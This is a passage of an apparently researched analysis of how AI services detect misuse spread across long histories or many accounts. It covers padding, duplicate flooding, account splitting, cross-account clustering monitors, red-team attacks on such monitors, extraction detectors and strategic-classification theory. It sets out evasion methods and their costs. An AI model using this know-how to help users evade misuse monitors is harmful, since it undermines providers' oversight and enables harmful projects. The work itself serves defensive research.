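Both account-level detectors clearly beat the request-level monitor, which missed more than half of the attacks. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the buffer detector and raised one fewer false flag, a difference that could easily be chance. The labelling of cases may also have helped Magnet. An attack counted as successful if the user obtained at least half of the items on a list of what the project required, and Magnet works from a similar list. Failed attack attempts apparently counted as innocent, although a service might well want to flag them.

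To test padding, Isak and Dressman added more and more harmless sessions to the attack scenarios. The F1 scores of all three detectors stayed fairly stable. In the paper's introduction, they cite their experiments as evidence that harmless sessions weaken the buffer detector, but this experiment does not support that claim.

The stable result makes sense for a buffer detector if the added sessions were ordinary conversations. The main test drew on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. A chat about holiday plans is very different from a description of phishing, so it would rarely take one of the buffer's 20 places.

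But the experiment lengthened only the attack histories, not the innocent ones. A checklist detector is likely to flag long innocent histories by mistake. Suppose a harmful project requires five capabilities, and Magnet flags an account that has obtained three of them. If the model wrongly ticks each capability in one session out of 1,000, independently of the others, Magnet would flag about 0.7% of innocent accounts with 100 sessions and 74% of those with 1,000. The service would have to raise its threshold or let old entries expire, and either change would make it easier for attackers to evade detection.

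### Flooding a history with duplicates

A user can also try to fill a buffer with copies of one suspicious message, so that other parts of the project no longer fit. Unlike padding, this adds material that is itself harmful. Isak and Dressman tested it on 100 attacks by copying the messages of one attack session up to 25 times.

| Copies | Recall, buffer detector | Recall, Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
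| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

Isak and Dressman emphasise the fall from 59% to 43%. With 100 cases, the standard error of a recall of 59% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.59 \times 0.41}{100}} \approx 4.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

so the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way. If the samples were independent, the difference between 59% and 43% would have a standard error of about 7 points. The fall of 16 points is therefore 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive but not overwhelming. If the researchers used the same 100 attacks each time, the comparison could be more precise than this.

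The pattern across all the copy counts is more convincing than the two end points alone. The buffer detector's recall stayed between 59% and 71% up to 15 copies, then dropped to about 44% at 20 copies, which is also the number of places in the buffer. If one message in the copied session scores higher than everything else, 20 copies of it fill the buffer, while 15 copies leave five places for the rest of the project.

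Magnet's recall varied between 62% and 73%, a difference that chance could produce. A copied session cannot remove anything from Magnet's inventory, so duplicates should not lower its recall.

The weakness is probably easy to fix. A service could delete duplicates before filling the buffer, and an account that sends the same suspicious message 20 times is easy to notice anyway. Isak and Dressman based their buffer detector on Azarafrooz's work, but the original design already has some protection. When its buffer is full, it merges the two most similar entries, taking into account how suspicious they are. Exact copies would merge first, and close paraphrases would probably merge soon after.

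### A newer test with light padding

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested newer models on harmful tasks that a user splits into small requests within one conversation. Its data include 582 padded conversations. Between each harmful request and the next, the researchers inserted a harmless one with a probability of one half. A typical attack had seven harmful requests, so it gained about three harmless ones.

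This padding is very light. If a detector summed the scores, going from seven requests to ten would weaken the evidence $d$ by only 16%. The main results also do not separate the padded conversations from the others, so they mostly show how well newer monitors recognise split-up tasks in general.

With Gemma 4, an open model from Google, a monitor that judged each of the agent's messages separately reached an AUC of 0.90, and one that processed the whole conversation so far reached 0.96. Brown and colleagues measured 0.60 for single requests, but on a different task. In this benchmark the monitor can judge the agent's actions, such as sending a fraudulent email, and at least one step is often suspicious by itself.

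One of the monitors resembled a buffer detector. A model picked out suspicious quotations from the conversation, and a second call to the model judged only those quotations and the user's opening message. The monitor's AUC was 0.95, no better than the AUC from processing the whole conversation. This differs from Azarafrooz's result, perhaps because a short conversation with little padding contains less to filter out.

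A monitor with a high AUC can still flag attacks at the wrong time. With false-positive rates of at most 10%, most of the monitors found 78% to 96% of the split-up attacks. But even the best one raised its first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack in only half of the cases. Most of the other flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A service that blocked users at the first flag would stop many attacks, but it would also block users for steps that innocent people take.

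### Why the results differ

The tests used very different amounts and kinds of padding.

| Test | Harmful share of the history | Harmless material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | From 1 in 2 down to 1 in 4,000 requests | Questions on the same subjects | Window fails, and most of the buffer's flags are wrong |
| Isak and Dressman | Falls as the history grows | Probably ordinary conversations | F1 fairly stable |
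| Azarafrooz | About 1 in 6 messages | Routine work for the same agent | Buffer does better than the whole log |
| Pramod and colleagues | About 7 in 10 requests | Requests from a matching harmless task | Main results do not isolate padding |

How closely the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones probably matters most, because it determines how many harmful requests reach the buffer. Suppose four of a user's 400 requests are harmful and the buffer has 30 places. If harmful requests score one standard deviation higher than harmless ones, as in Brown and colleagues' test, only about one of the four would enter. If they score three standard deviations higher, nearly all four would. Padding questions about dangerous biology with recipes is closer to the second case, while padding them with ordinary biology homework is closer to the first. An honest biology student is also closer to the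 first case.

Better judges also explain some of the difference. Brown and colleagues used Llama 3 models, while the 2026 tests used Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4. Brown and colleagues' own results improved from 0.79 to 0.86 with a better judge and the same kind of buffer. However, even a better judge cannot assess a request that never entered the buffer.

None of these experiments tested a recent model with hundreds of harmless requests on the same subject for each harmful one. The simulated users also didn't choose their padding by watching how the detector reacted. Azarafrooz's rewording comes closest to this, and it cut the whole-log detector's recall from 88% to 50% without adding any messages.

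## What changes when the work is split across accounts?

Splitting lowers the evidence in every account. The earlier account with 150 harmful requests among 10,000 had $d = 3$, which gave the service an even chance of flagging it. If its owner spreads the same requests evenly over 25 accounts, each account has 6 harmful requests among 400. With harmful requests again scoring two standard deviations higher than innocent ones, the evidence in each account is

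$$d = \frac{6 \times 2}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.6$$

Dividing a history evenly among $k$ accounts divides $d$ by $\sqrt{k}$. With 25 accounts, each has about a 0.8% chance of being flagged, and the service has about a 19% chance of flagging at least one. If it does, a reviewer would see only six mildly suspicious requests, and a ban would remove only one of the 25 accounts.

In this example, splitting works only because each account also contains many harmless requests. An account with only the six harmful requests would have $d = 12/\sqrt{6} \approx 4.9$, so the service would probably flag it.

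### Pooling the right accounts

The service can respond by pooling accounts, which means judging their combined activity as one history. Pooling the 25 accounts that share the work restores $d = 3$. If the service also pools 75 innocent accounts of the same size, the 150 harmful requests are among 40,000 and $d$ falls to 1.5.

Missing some of the user's accounts does the same kind of damage. Let $a$ be the share of the user's accounts that the service finds, and $b$ the share of the pooled accounts that really belong to the user. If all the accounts are the same size and the harmful requests are evenly spread,

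$$d_{\text{pooled}} = d_{\text{all}}\sqrt{ab}$$

where $d_{\text{all}}$ is the evidence in a perfect pool. With the 75 innocent accounts, $a = 1$ and $b = 1/4$. Finding only a quarter of the user's accounts, with no innocent ones among them, would also halve the evidence. Linking errors therefore act like padding, with other customers supplying the harmless requests.

A checklist detector has the opposite problem. Pooling 100 innocent accounts with ten sessions each gives Magnet as many chances to tick a box by mistake as one account with 1,000 sessions. In the earlier example, that many chances led to a false flag 74% of the time.

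The service also has to find the group, and it can't do that reliably from suspicion scores alone. Suppose it takes 1,000 innocent accounts of equal size and pools the 25 with the highest totals. By chance alone, those 25 would typically have a combined $d$ of about 11.7, far above the real group's 3. So the service needs some other reason to group accounts, such as a shared payment card or similar text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that language models can use text to link pseudonymous accounts at scale.

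### A monitor that groups similar requests

In May 2026, Brown and co-authors followed their benchmark with *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, which tests a way of pooling requests without knowing who owns the accounts. They built an attack to test it on, in which a supervisor model divides a cybersecurity task among worker agents that each see only a small part of it. A standard request-level monitor caught this attack about a fifth as often as earlier agent attacks.

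The attack gave a weak model much of a stronger model's ability. On ten hard security puzzles, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved nothing alone. It solved 37% to 40% with ten GPT-5.2 workers but only 20% with 20 workers, perhaps because combining so many partial answers is difficult. A stronger supervisor, GLM-5, solved 90% alone, so it had little to gain from the workers. These percentages come from ten puzzles and a few repetitions, so small differences mean little.

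The defence works as follows:

1. A first monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. An embedding model converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Requests about similar things get similar numbers.
3. The system assigns the request to a cluster of similar requests, whichever accounts they came from.
4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious excerpts.
5. If the request or its cluster has accumulated enough suspicious evidence, a language model reads the excerpts together and decides whether to allow the request.

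In effect, each cluster has its own buffer detector. The judge in the last step receives a cluster summary and the excerpts, each labeled with its suspicion score and a session identifier. The judge is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and not to block people merely for mentioning vulnerabilities or security exercises. The instructions also include a warning that the policy is deliberately conservative and may block legitimate defensive work.

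The similar requests in a cluster may come from one person or from many strangers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) adapts the design to examine this problem, keeping the visible requests the same and varying whether the people behind a cluster are working together or independently. A monitor with access only to the requests cannot tell these cases apart. Five students who each ask about a different part of the same security exercise can look like one attacker with five accounts.

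### How much the grouping helped

Brown and co-authors mixed the attacks with simulated traffic containing 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones. The table gives recall over whole attacks and the false-positive rate over single conversations.

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Cross-account | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
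| 10 times | Request-level | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Request-level | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times | Request-level | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The benefit is clearest in the last two rows, where the request-level monitor had to flag about twice as many harmless conversations to catch 85% of attacks.

The researchers report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this directly, because the comparisons at 10 and 100 times use different false-positive rates, but the formula for pooling suggests why. If half of the requests in a cluster belong to an attack and the harmless requests then grow tenfold, the attack's share falls to one in 11 and the evidence in the summed score falls by a factor of about 2.3. Keeping only the most suspicious excerpts reduces this loss,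 as in any buffer detector. However, the harmless requests in a cluster about hacking will often come from security researchers, and these can score high enough to take up places in the buffer.

At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would flag 14,700 of every million innocent conversations, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 1,200 hours. The actual number of false flags would depend on how much of a service's traffic concerned security. As in the earlier example with a million accounts, nearly all the flags would probably be wrong, because real misuse is likely to be much rarer than in the harder test, where it made up one conversation in 101.

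The monitor also has to catch attacks early. Brown and co-authors counted the harmful steps an attacker took before a flag, and counted a missed attack at its full length. At 100 times the harmless traffic, the figure for the slowest 1% of cases was 25.4 steps with the cross-account monitor, about 30% lower than the 37.2 with the request-level one. At this setting, the cross-account monitor missed 15% of attacks and the request-level monitor missed about 32%, so the figure partly measures the length of the missed attacks and is a poor guide to how soon the monitor stops a typical one. Pramod and colleagues measured timing more directly, but only for projects split within one conversation.

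The extra checks add negligible delay for about 99% of traffic because the system rarely calls the judge. It compares each new request with the existing clusters instead of re-sorting all past requests, so the computation and memory this step needs grow in proportion to the number of clusters.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, then spent two months testing successive versions of the monitor. They produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions, using 1,159 user IDs. They had far more help than an ordinary attacker would have, because they could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments and could clear the monitor's memory.

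The exercise exposed two main weaknesses. First, related requests were sometimes split between neighbouring clusters, so each cluster held only part of the evidence and the review came late. This corresponds to a low $a$ in the pooling formula. The final version therefore matches each request to a set of related clusters. Second, ambiguous excerpts stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused many false positives, which mainly hurt honest users. To reduce these, the researchers removed duplicates and gave the judge only the most suspicious excerpts.

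The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Attackers tried many variants of the same jailbreak and kept reusing them after switching user IDs, which helped the monitor link their activity. As related activity built up across sessions, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off.

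The monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which red-teamers tried to mislead the judge with false information. It also caught all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation, but with so few sessions, the true rate could be as low as about 88%.

The exercise may exaggerate how much attackers repeat themselves. Six people working on a limited set of tasks for two months will probably reuse more material than six strangers with different aims. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* provides some evidence from real services too, as it describes attackers repeatedly using similar prompts.

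All of these results come from simulated traffic and one family of tasks, cybersecurity exercises with a clear solution. A slow fraud or a biology project might leave much less repeated text for clustering to detect. Brown and co-authors say that their monitor does not solve the problem. An attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the tasks can still hide evidence and complete part of the work.

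### Pooling a whole stream of traffic

A service could also pool all its traffic and look for an unusual mix of requests. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested this on model extraction, where someone collects a model's answers to train a copy.

Their detector takes a window of 1,500 requests and compares it with past harmless traffic. It converts the requests into embeddings and calculates

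$$\text{MMD}^2 = S_{\text{window}} + S_{\text{past}} - 2S_{\text{between}}$$

where MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. $S_{\text{window}}$ and $S_{\text{past}}$ are the average similarities between requests within each group, and $S_{\text{between}}$ is the average similarity between requests from different groups. If the two groups have the same mix of topics, the result is close to zero.

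If a share $\rho$ of the window comes from the attack, the expected value is proportional to $\rho^2$. Halving the attack's share therefore leaves only a quarter of the signal. Averaged over 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic, the detector caught:

- 100% of windows when a quarter of the requests came from the attack
- 93.7% when a tenth did
- 59.0% when a twentieth did

In these measurements, the detector still works when linking errors put a few innocent users in the same window, but it weakens quickly once the attack makes up less than a tenth of that window.

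The detector flagged only 0.3% of harmless windows, but the evaluation was fairly easy. Liu and colleagues drew the harmless test windows and the reference traffic from the same collections, so the normal mix of topics didn't change between them. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran the same kind of test on real ChatGPT conversations from successive weeks. It raised false alarms 11.6% of the time, against a target of 1%. A detector for pooled traffic has to tolerate changes in what people ask about, such as those at the start of a school term.

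### Looking for accounts that move together

Khilar also tested detectors that look for a suspicious group of accounts. The tests simulated an extraction project with 50 accounts, which together sent about 1,640 requests a week. Each account sent about as many requests as a typical user, so none stood out by volume. Khilar developed the detectors on one set of weeks of traffic, fixed every setting, then ran them once on 17 later weeks.

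Detectors that judged each account separately caught almost nothing. Higher criticism across the accounts also failed, because it detects a few accounts with extreme scores and this project had none. Three detectors that compared accounts with each other caught 86% to 100% of projects built from a public collection of maths problems, with about 2% false alarms.

When half of the project's requests were padding, in the form of natural requests from real users, the detection rate of two of the three detectors fell to zero in the later weeks. The third detector still caught 50% to 96% of the padded projects, depending on the test.

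This third detector describes each account by a vector $y$, a list of numbers that shows how the account's mix of topics differs from recent traffic. After removing any shift common to all accounts, it compares each pair of accounts $i$ and $j$ by calculating

$$r_{ij} = \frac{y_i \cdot y_j}{\lVert y_i \rVert\,\lVert y_j \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the two accounts differ from normal in exactly the same direction and around 0 if their differences are unrelated. Dividing by the vectors' lengths keeps the size of each difference from affecting the result. Padding shrinks an account's difference from normal and adds some noise, but a shared direction remains. The 50 accounts form 1,225 pairs, so even a weak tendency in the same direction can add up to a clear pattern. The detector never compares an account with itself, so one person with an unusual hobby cannot dominate the result.

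Honest people coordinate too, which limits all of these methods. A homework deadline sends many students to the same problems, and a company may run the same script from several accounts. Khilar argues that a project can be detected only if it stands out more than the most distinctive innocent group that week. Suppose that in a share $\pi$ of weeks, independently of other traffic, a group of innocent users behaves exactly like the project. A detector with a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ can then catch the project at most $\alpha/\pi$ of the time. If $\alpha$ is 1% and such a group appears in one week out of ten, the limit is 10%.

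False alarms are a practical problem for customers who test models. When Khilar simulated an honest team running a standard set of maths questions from ten accounts, the detector that had resisted padding raised an alarm every time. With three accounts, it did so 34% of the time. The detector only picks up a coordinated change of topic, so a reviewer still has to find out why the accounts are asking the same things.

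Avoiding detection made training less effective in Khilar's tests. A small model trained on 3,000 unpadded requests and their answers gained 10.4 percentage points on a school maths test. Padding half of the requests reduced the gain by 2.8 points, and the best project that escaped every detector gained only 4.4 points, or about 18 of the test's 400 problems. This loss disappeared when the model being trained already had the underlying skill. One such model gained 9.8 points from only 100 requests, and padded requests worked equally well.

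The biggest obstacle for a real service is scale. In the tests on later weeks, the project controlled at least roughly one in nine accounts. When its share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught the project reliably and kept false alarms near the target. A project with 50 accounts on a service of 100,000 would have a share of only 0.05%. In simulated populations of growing size, the true group still scored above the threshold, but the detector stopped picking out the right accounts. As in the example with 1,000 innocent accounts, the evidence is there, but the service has to know which accounts to pool.

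Knowing a few of a project's accounts can make it much easier to find the rest. When Khilar gave the detector 30% of a project's accounts, it recovered 96% to 100% of the full group. A real service would probably do worse, because Khilar chose the threshold on the test data and assumed that the service knew the size of the group. Still, the result suggests that a service could usefully link a few accounts through payments, devices or a repeated prompt, then use the content of their requests to look for the others. Khilar notes that Anthropic linked the accounts in one large extraction campaign through a fixed prompt they all used.

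## What does theory say about detectors that users adapt to?

In most of the tests so far, the researchers fixed the padding or the number of accounts in advance. Real users can see how a service reacts and then change what they do. Strategic classification is the theory of classifiers whose subjects spend money or effort to change their behaviour and get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success at school. Once parents know the rule, they can buy books they don't read, and the number stops being a useful predictor.

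The model is a game with two moves. First, the service commits to a rule $f$, which gives every history either $+1$ (clear) or $-1$ (flagged). Then each user, who knows the rule, can change their history from $x$ to $y$ at a cost $c(x, y)$. The user's best response is

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\; \big[f(y) - c(x, y)\big]$$

Being cleared instead of flagged raises the user's payoff by 2, from $-1$ to $+1$. A user who would otherwise be flagged therefore looks for the history that the rule clears with the smallest loss from switching, and switches if that loss is less than 2. If every such switch loses more than 2, the user changes nothing.

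The service chooses its rule with this response in mind. If $h(x)$ is the correct verdict on the original history and $D$ is the distribution of original histories, the service's objective is

$$\max_{f}\; \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\big]$$

A detector that users adapt to has to classify them correctly after they have reacted to it, while an ordinary classifier only has to classify an input $x$ that doesn't change in response.

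### The price of padding

Suppose a service flags an account if a classifier marks more than 5% of its requests as harmful. A user with 40 harmful requests needs a history of 800 to stay within the limit, so they have to add 760 harmless requests. At one cent each, these cost $7.60. A limit of 1% raises this to 3,960 harmless requests and $39.60. In general, hiding $h$ harmful requests under a limit $s$, at a price of $k$ per harmless request, costs

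$$k\,h\,\frac{1 - s}{s}$$

If the user would pay up to $20 to avoid a flag, they will pad under the 5% limit but not under the 1% limit. Twenty dollars of padding could hide up to 105 harmful requests under the 5% limit, but only 20 under the 1% limit.

The stricter limit also flags more innocent users. If the classifier wrongly marks one in 200 harmless requests as misuse, then among innocent accounts with 100 requests each, the 5% limit flags about one in 80,000 and the 1% limit flags about one in 11.

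A service can also force users to pad more by changing the form of the rule. Under a fixed limit on the harmful share, the number of innocent requests a user must add grows in proportion to the number of harmful ones. Under a threshold on the summed score that the service adjusts for volume, it grows roughly with the square of the number of harmful requests. The table uses the earlier assumption that harmful requests score two standard deviations higher than innocent ones. The user still has an even chance of being flagged under the adjusted threshold, but no chance under the 5% limit.

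| Harmful requests | Cost of padding, 5% limit | Cost of padding, adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $7.60 | $6.71 |
| 80 | $15.20 | $27.64 |
| 400 | $76.00 | $707.11 |

These prices apply only if users pay for each request. On a flat monthly subscription, extra requests take time but add no charge until the user reaches a usage limit.

### Finding a good rule

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to choose the rule when costs are "separable". This roughly means that each state has a fixed cost, however someone reached it, so going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 more books. The service calculates how far each person in a sample could raise their score with what they are willing to spend, then sets the threshold that would produce the fewest mistakes after everyone has adapted. In effect, it raises the threshold by the amount that people are willing to spend. On spam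 data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, this method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the rule only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

Without assumptions about how hard it is for users to change their behavior, finding a rule that comes close to the best one is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a locally optimal rule, one that no small change would improve, cannot be found in polynomial time unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same. Both results concern the worst case, so a particular service may still find a good rule easily.

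Making a threshold stricter to offset gaming works badly if honest people don't also adapt. For example, a school that expects every family to buy 50 extra books will reject good pupils whose parents bought none. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) point out that the best spam filter in a model where everyone adapts might be accurate only if legitimate senders also rewrote their emails to get past it. In their own model, only spammers adapt. That assumption fits padding better, because innocent users have no reason to send filler.

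Dong and colleagues also drop the assumption that the service knows what manipulation costs each user. The service sees only the altered data, learns afterwards whether the sender was a spammer, and updates its rule over many rounds. Under some conditions on the costs, its average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule in hindsight, allowing for how spammers would have responded to that rule. Detecting misuse is harder because the service rarely learns whether the accounts it never reviewed were misusing it.

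The number of options users have also affects how fast the service can learn. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, let $k$ be the largest number of altered versions that any user can choose from. If the service sees each user's original data before choosing its rule, its worst-case number of mistakes grows with $\log k$, which is only about 7 when $k$ is 1,000. If it must choose before seeing any data and then sees only the altered version, the number grows roughly with $k$ itself, at least for methods that don't use randomness.

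Cohen and colleagues also show that without some limit on $k$, even very simple kinds of rule become impossible to learn. Users who pad their history have almost unlimited options, because any harmless requests will do. A service can reduce the number of options that matter by basing its rule on a few summary figures, such as the share of harmful requests, instead of the full text of the history.

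### Random checks

A service can also check some accounts by hand. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add such audits to the model. Suppose that an audit catches a cheat with probability $p$, that being caught costs the cheat $L$ in total, including the benefit they were hoping for, and that gaming the rule would otherwise bring a profit of $D$. In the simplest version of their model, cheating stops paying when

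$$p\,L \geq D$$

The user with a $20 project and $7.60 of padding makes a profit of $12.40. If being caught costs them $62 in total, reviewers have to catch 20% of padded accounts to cancel out that profit on average. If they lose only the $20 project because they can replace the account for free, reviewers have to catch 62%. Cheap accounts therefore make a ban less of a deterrent, even for users who never split their work.

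Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that overall welfare is highest when there is just enough auditing to deter gaming, because audits sometimes accuse honest people. Frequent checks with mild penalties can deter gaming as well as rare checks with harsh ones. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks with harsh penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks with mild ones.

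### Secret rules

AI companies don't publish their thresholds, so users have to guess them. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. A user can test the rule by seeing whether the service flags an account. If the results were perfectly reliable, seven tests could locate a limit between 0 and 100% to within one percentage point, since each test can halve the remaining range. Real results are noisier, and a flagged user may lose the account, so expensive accounts also make a secret rule harder to learn.

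Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study users who learn a secret rule from examples, such as their friends' loan applications and the results. These users respond to their own estimate $\hat f$ instead of the true rule $f$. The "price of opacity" is the resulting change in the service's error rate:

$$\text{POP} = \text{err}(f, \hat f) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

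where $\text{err}(f, g)$ is the error rate of rule $f$ when users respond to $g$. If the price is positive, the service would do better to publish the rule.

Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a lending website, and simulated how applicants would respond. Keeping the lending rule secret added about nine percentage points to the error rate when applicants had seen only a few examples, and about four when they had seen 4,096. The lender had set a high bar because it expected applicants to improve their figures, and many good applicants misjudged how much improvement they needed. With few examples, about half of the good applicants were denied a loan they would have got under a public rule.

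The result probably doesn't apply to padding. Ghalme and colleagues prove that keeping a fixed rule secret can only turn acceptances into rejections, since knowing the rule can only help a user get past it. In lending, some of the people rejected this way are good applicants. But if only people misusing a service respond to its rule, all of the extra rejections are correct, so the price of opacity is never positive. For example, a user with 40 harmful requests who thought the 5% limit was 10% would add only 360 harmless ones, and the service would flag the account.

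However, honest users sometimes change their behavior in response to detectors. A security researcher who has heard about bans might avoid legitimate questions or word them strangely, without knowing whether this helps. If many people do this, secrecy makes the detector less accurate as well as less fair.

Secrecy can also slow the service's learning. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers users who know only past rules, as when universities publish last year's cut-off scores. These users respond to a weighted average of the old rules, with each rule counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one that followed it. The service's worst-case number of mistakes can be $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as high as with a public rule, which is 10 times as high if $\gamma = 0.9$. In other cases it can be $k_{\text{in}}$ times as high, where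 $k_{\text{in}}$ is the largest number of different starting points that users can make look the same.

One cause is that users who misunderstand the rule may alter their data even when this gains them nothing, so the service can no longer tell what the data was originally. But Shao and colleagues count every mistake equally and let honest users manipulate their data too. For misuse detection, their result is a reason to collect some data that users had no motive to alter. It is a weaker reason to publish the threshold, and Dworetzky and Fridrich's steganography experiments favoured secrecy.

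### Who adapts faster

In the basic model, the service moves first, users respond immediately, and the service then waits. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, let both sides learn at their own speed. If the service updates more slowly than users adapt, it still moves first. For example, a spam filter that stays the same for months gives spammers time to find the emails most likely to get through.

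A slow service therefore has to choose a rule that will still work after users have adapted to it. Fitting the new rule to last quarter's histories isn't enough, because users wrote those histories in response to the old rule. If many users had padded their histories just enough to stay under a 5% limit, the data would show a cluster of accounts just under 5%. A new limit of 4% would catch them once, and they would then add a little more padding.

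If the service updates much faster than users adapt, users in effect move first and the service responds. A spammer who changes tactics once a week, against a filter that retrains every few hours, has to choose emails that will still get through after the filter has adjusted to them. Users can also exploit this order. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then log back on.

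Surprisingly, both sides can benefit when users move first. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, a service predicts a score from data that users can shift by up to a distance $B$. With $B = 2$ and the other quantities set to 1, the results are:

| | Service moves first | Users move first |
|---|---|---|
| Service's extra prediction loss | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Users' average gain in score | 0.40 | 0.50 |
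| Size of the shift | 2 | 1 |

When users move first, they benefit from limiting how much they manipulate their data. A shift of size $m$ raises their score by $m/(1 + m^2)$, because the service gives less weight to data that users manipulate more. The gain is largest at $m = 1$.

This example treats all users as one player with a shared interest in keeping the service's trust. People who misuse an AI service have little reason to act together like this. If one of them pads less, the service will still retrain because of everyone else's padding. Someone who needs only a week to finish a project also doesn't care how the detector will work in a month. Fast retraining still helps against them, mainly because it leaves less time to exploit each version of the rule.

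### Users who misjudge the rule

People often respond badly even to rules they can see. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 people to advise a relative applying to college. The participants saw a chart of how much weight an AI system gave to each part of the application, and had ten hours of preparation to divide among the parts. When the weights were similar, 35 of 52 participants found the best split, but only 6 of 48 did when the weights were very different. Most participants gave too little time to the most important part.

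When users respond poorly to a detector, they can hurt the service. Ebrahimi and colleagues give examples in which many qualified people fall short of a threshold they could have reached, while unqualified people overshoot it. This should be less of a problem with padding, because honest users don't need to respond.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) builds some common biases into the model. People fear losses more than they value equal gains, judge results against a personal reference point, and overestimate small chances. The paper describes two ways a rule designed for perfectly rational users can fail: it can guard against manipulation that never happens ("over-defence"), or people can manipulate more than the service expected ("under-defence").

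Both can happen in the padding example. If most people who misuse the service never think of padding, lowering the limit from 5% to 1% flags many innocent accounts for little benefit. The 1% limit also does not deter someone so afraid of losing their account that they will pay $40 to protect a $20 project.

Lv and colleagues tested two classifiers on a spam dataset with simulated users. The one designed for rational users was 83.9% accurate with rational users but 78.4% accurate with biased ones. Their classifier, designed for biased users, was 89.3% accurate with biased users and 82.9% with rational ones. But the simulated biases came from the same psychological theory as their classifier, so the test mostly shows how much a service gains if it already has the right theory of its users. No comparable experiment has measured how people pad accounts on a real AI service.

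### Can any rule resist both padding and splitting?

All these models let a user change one history. A user who also splits work across accounts raises a more basic problem. Suppose a service applies the same rule separately to each account and looks only at that account's requests. It might want the rule to have two properties:

- **Resistance to padding:** If the rule flags a history, it still flags that history after the user adds any other activity.
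- **Resistance to splitting:** If the rule flags a history, then however the user divides it among accounts, the rule flags at least one of them.

A rule with both properties cannot catch compositional harm. Because the rule resists splitting, if a flagged history is divided into two parts, each with at least one request, the rule flags at least one of them. The same holds when that part is divided, so repeated division must end with a single request that the rule flags alone. For a history of 400 requests, halving the flagged part each time takes at most nine divisions.

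So a rule that resists splitting flags a history only if the history contains a request that it would flag alone. Resistance to padding gives the reverse: if the rule flags a request alone, it also flags every history that contains this request. Writing $F = 1$ for flagged and $F = 0$ for clear, the two properties together mean that

$$F(H) = \max_{r \in H} F(\{r\})$$

for every history $H$ with requests $r$. This is just a request-level monitor that flags an account after its first suspicious request. In a project with compositional harm, every piece looks harmless alone, so the rule clears the whole project.

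Each detector described earlier requires a tradeoff. The table assumes nonnegative suspicion scores and fixed thresholds unless otherwise noted.

| Rule | Resists padding | Resists splitting | Can flag a history with no suspicious single request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average score or harmful share | No | Yes | No |
| Sum of scores | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sum, adjusted for volume | No | No | Yes |
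| Checklist | Yes | No | Yes |

Splitting a history across accounts doesn't help users evade the table's limit on the harmful share of requests. If more than 5% of the whole history is harmful, more than 5% of at least one part must be too. But the proof requires the limit to apply from an account's first request, so the rule flags an account whose only request was marked as harmful by the classifier. If a service waits for more requests before applying the limit, splitting can help users evade it.

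Random decisions don't avoid the problem. Suppose the rule flags a history $H$ with probability $P(H)$, independently for each account, and splitting must never lower the chance that the service flags at least one account. The same repeated division then gives

$$P(H) \leq 1 - \prod_{r \in H}\big(1 - P(\{r\})\big)$$

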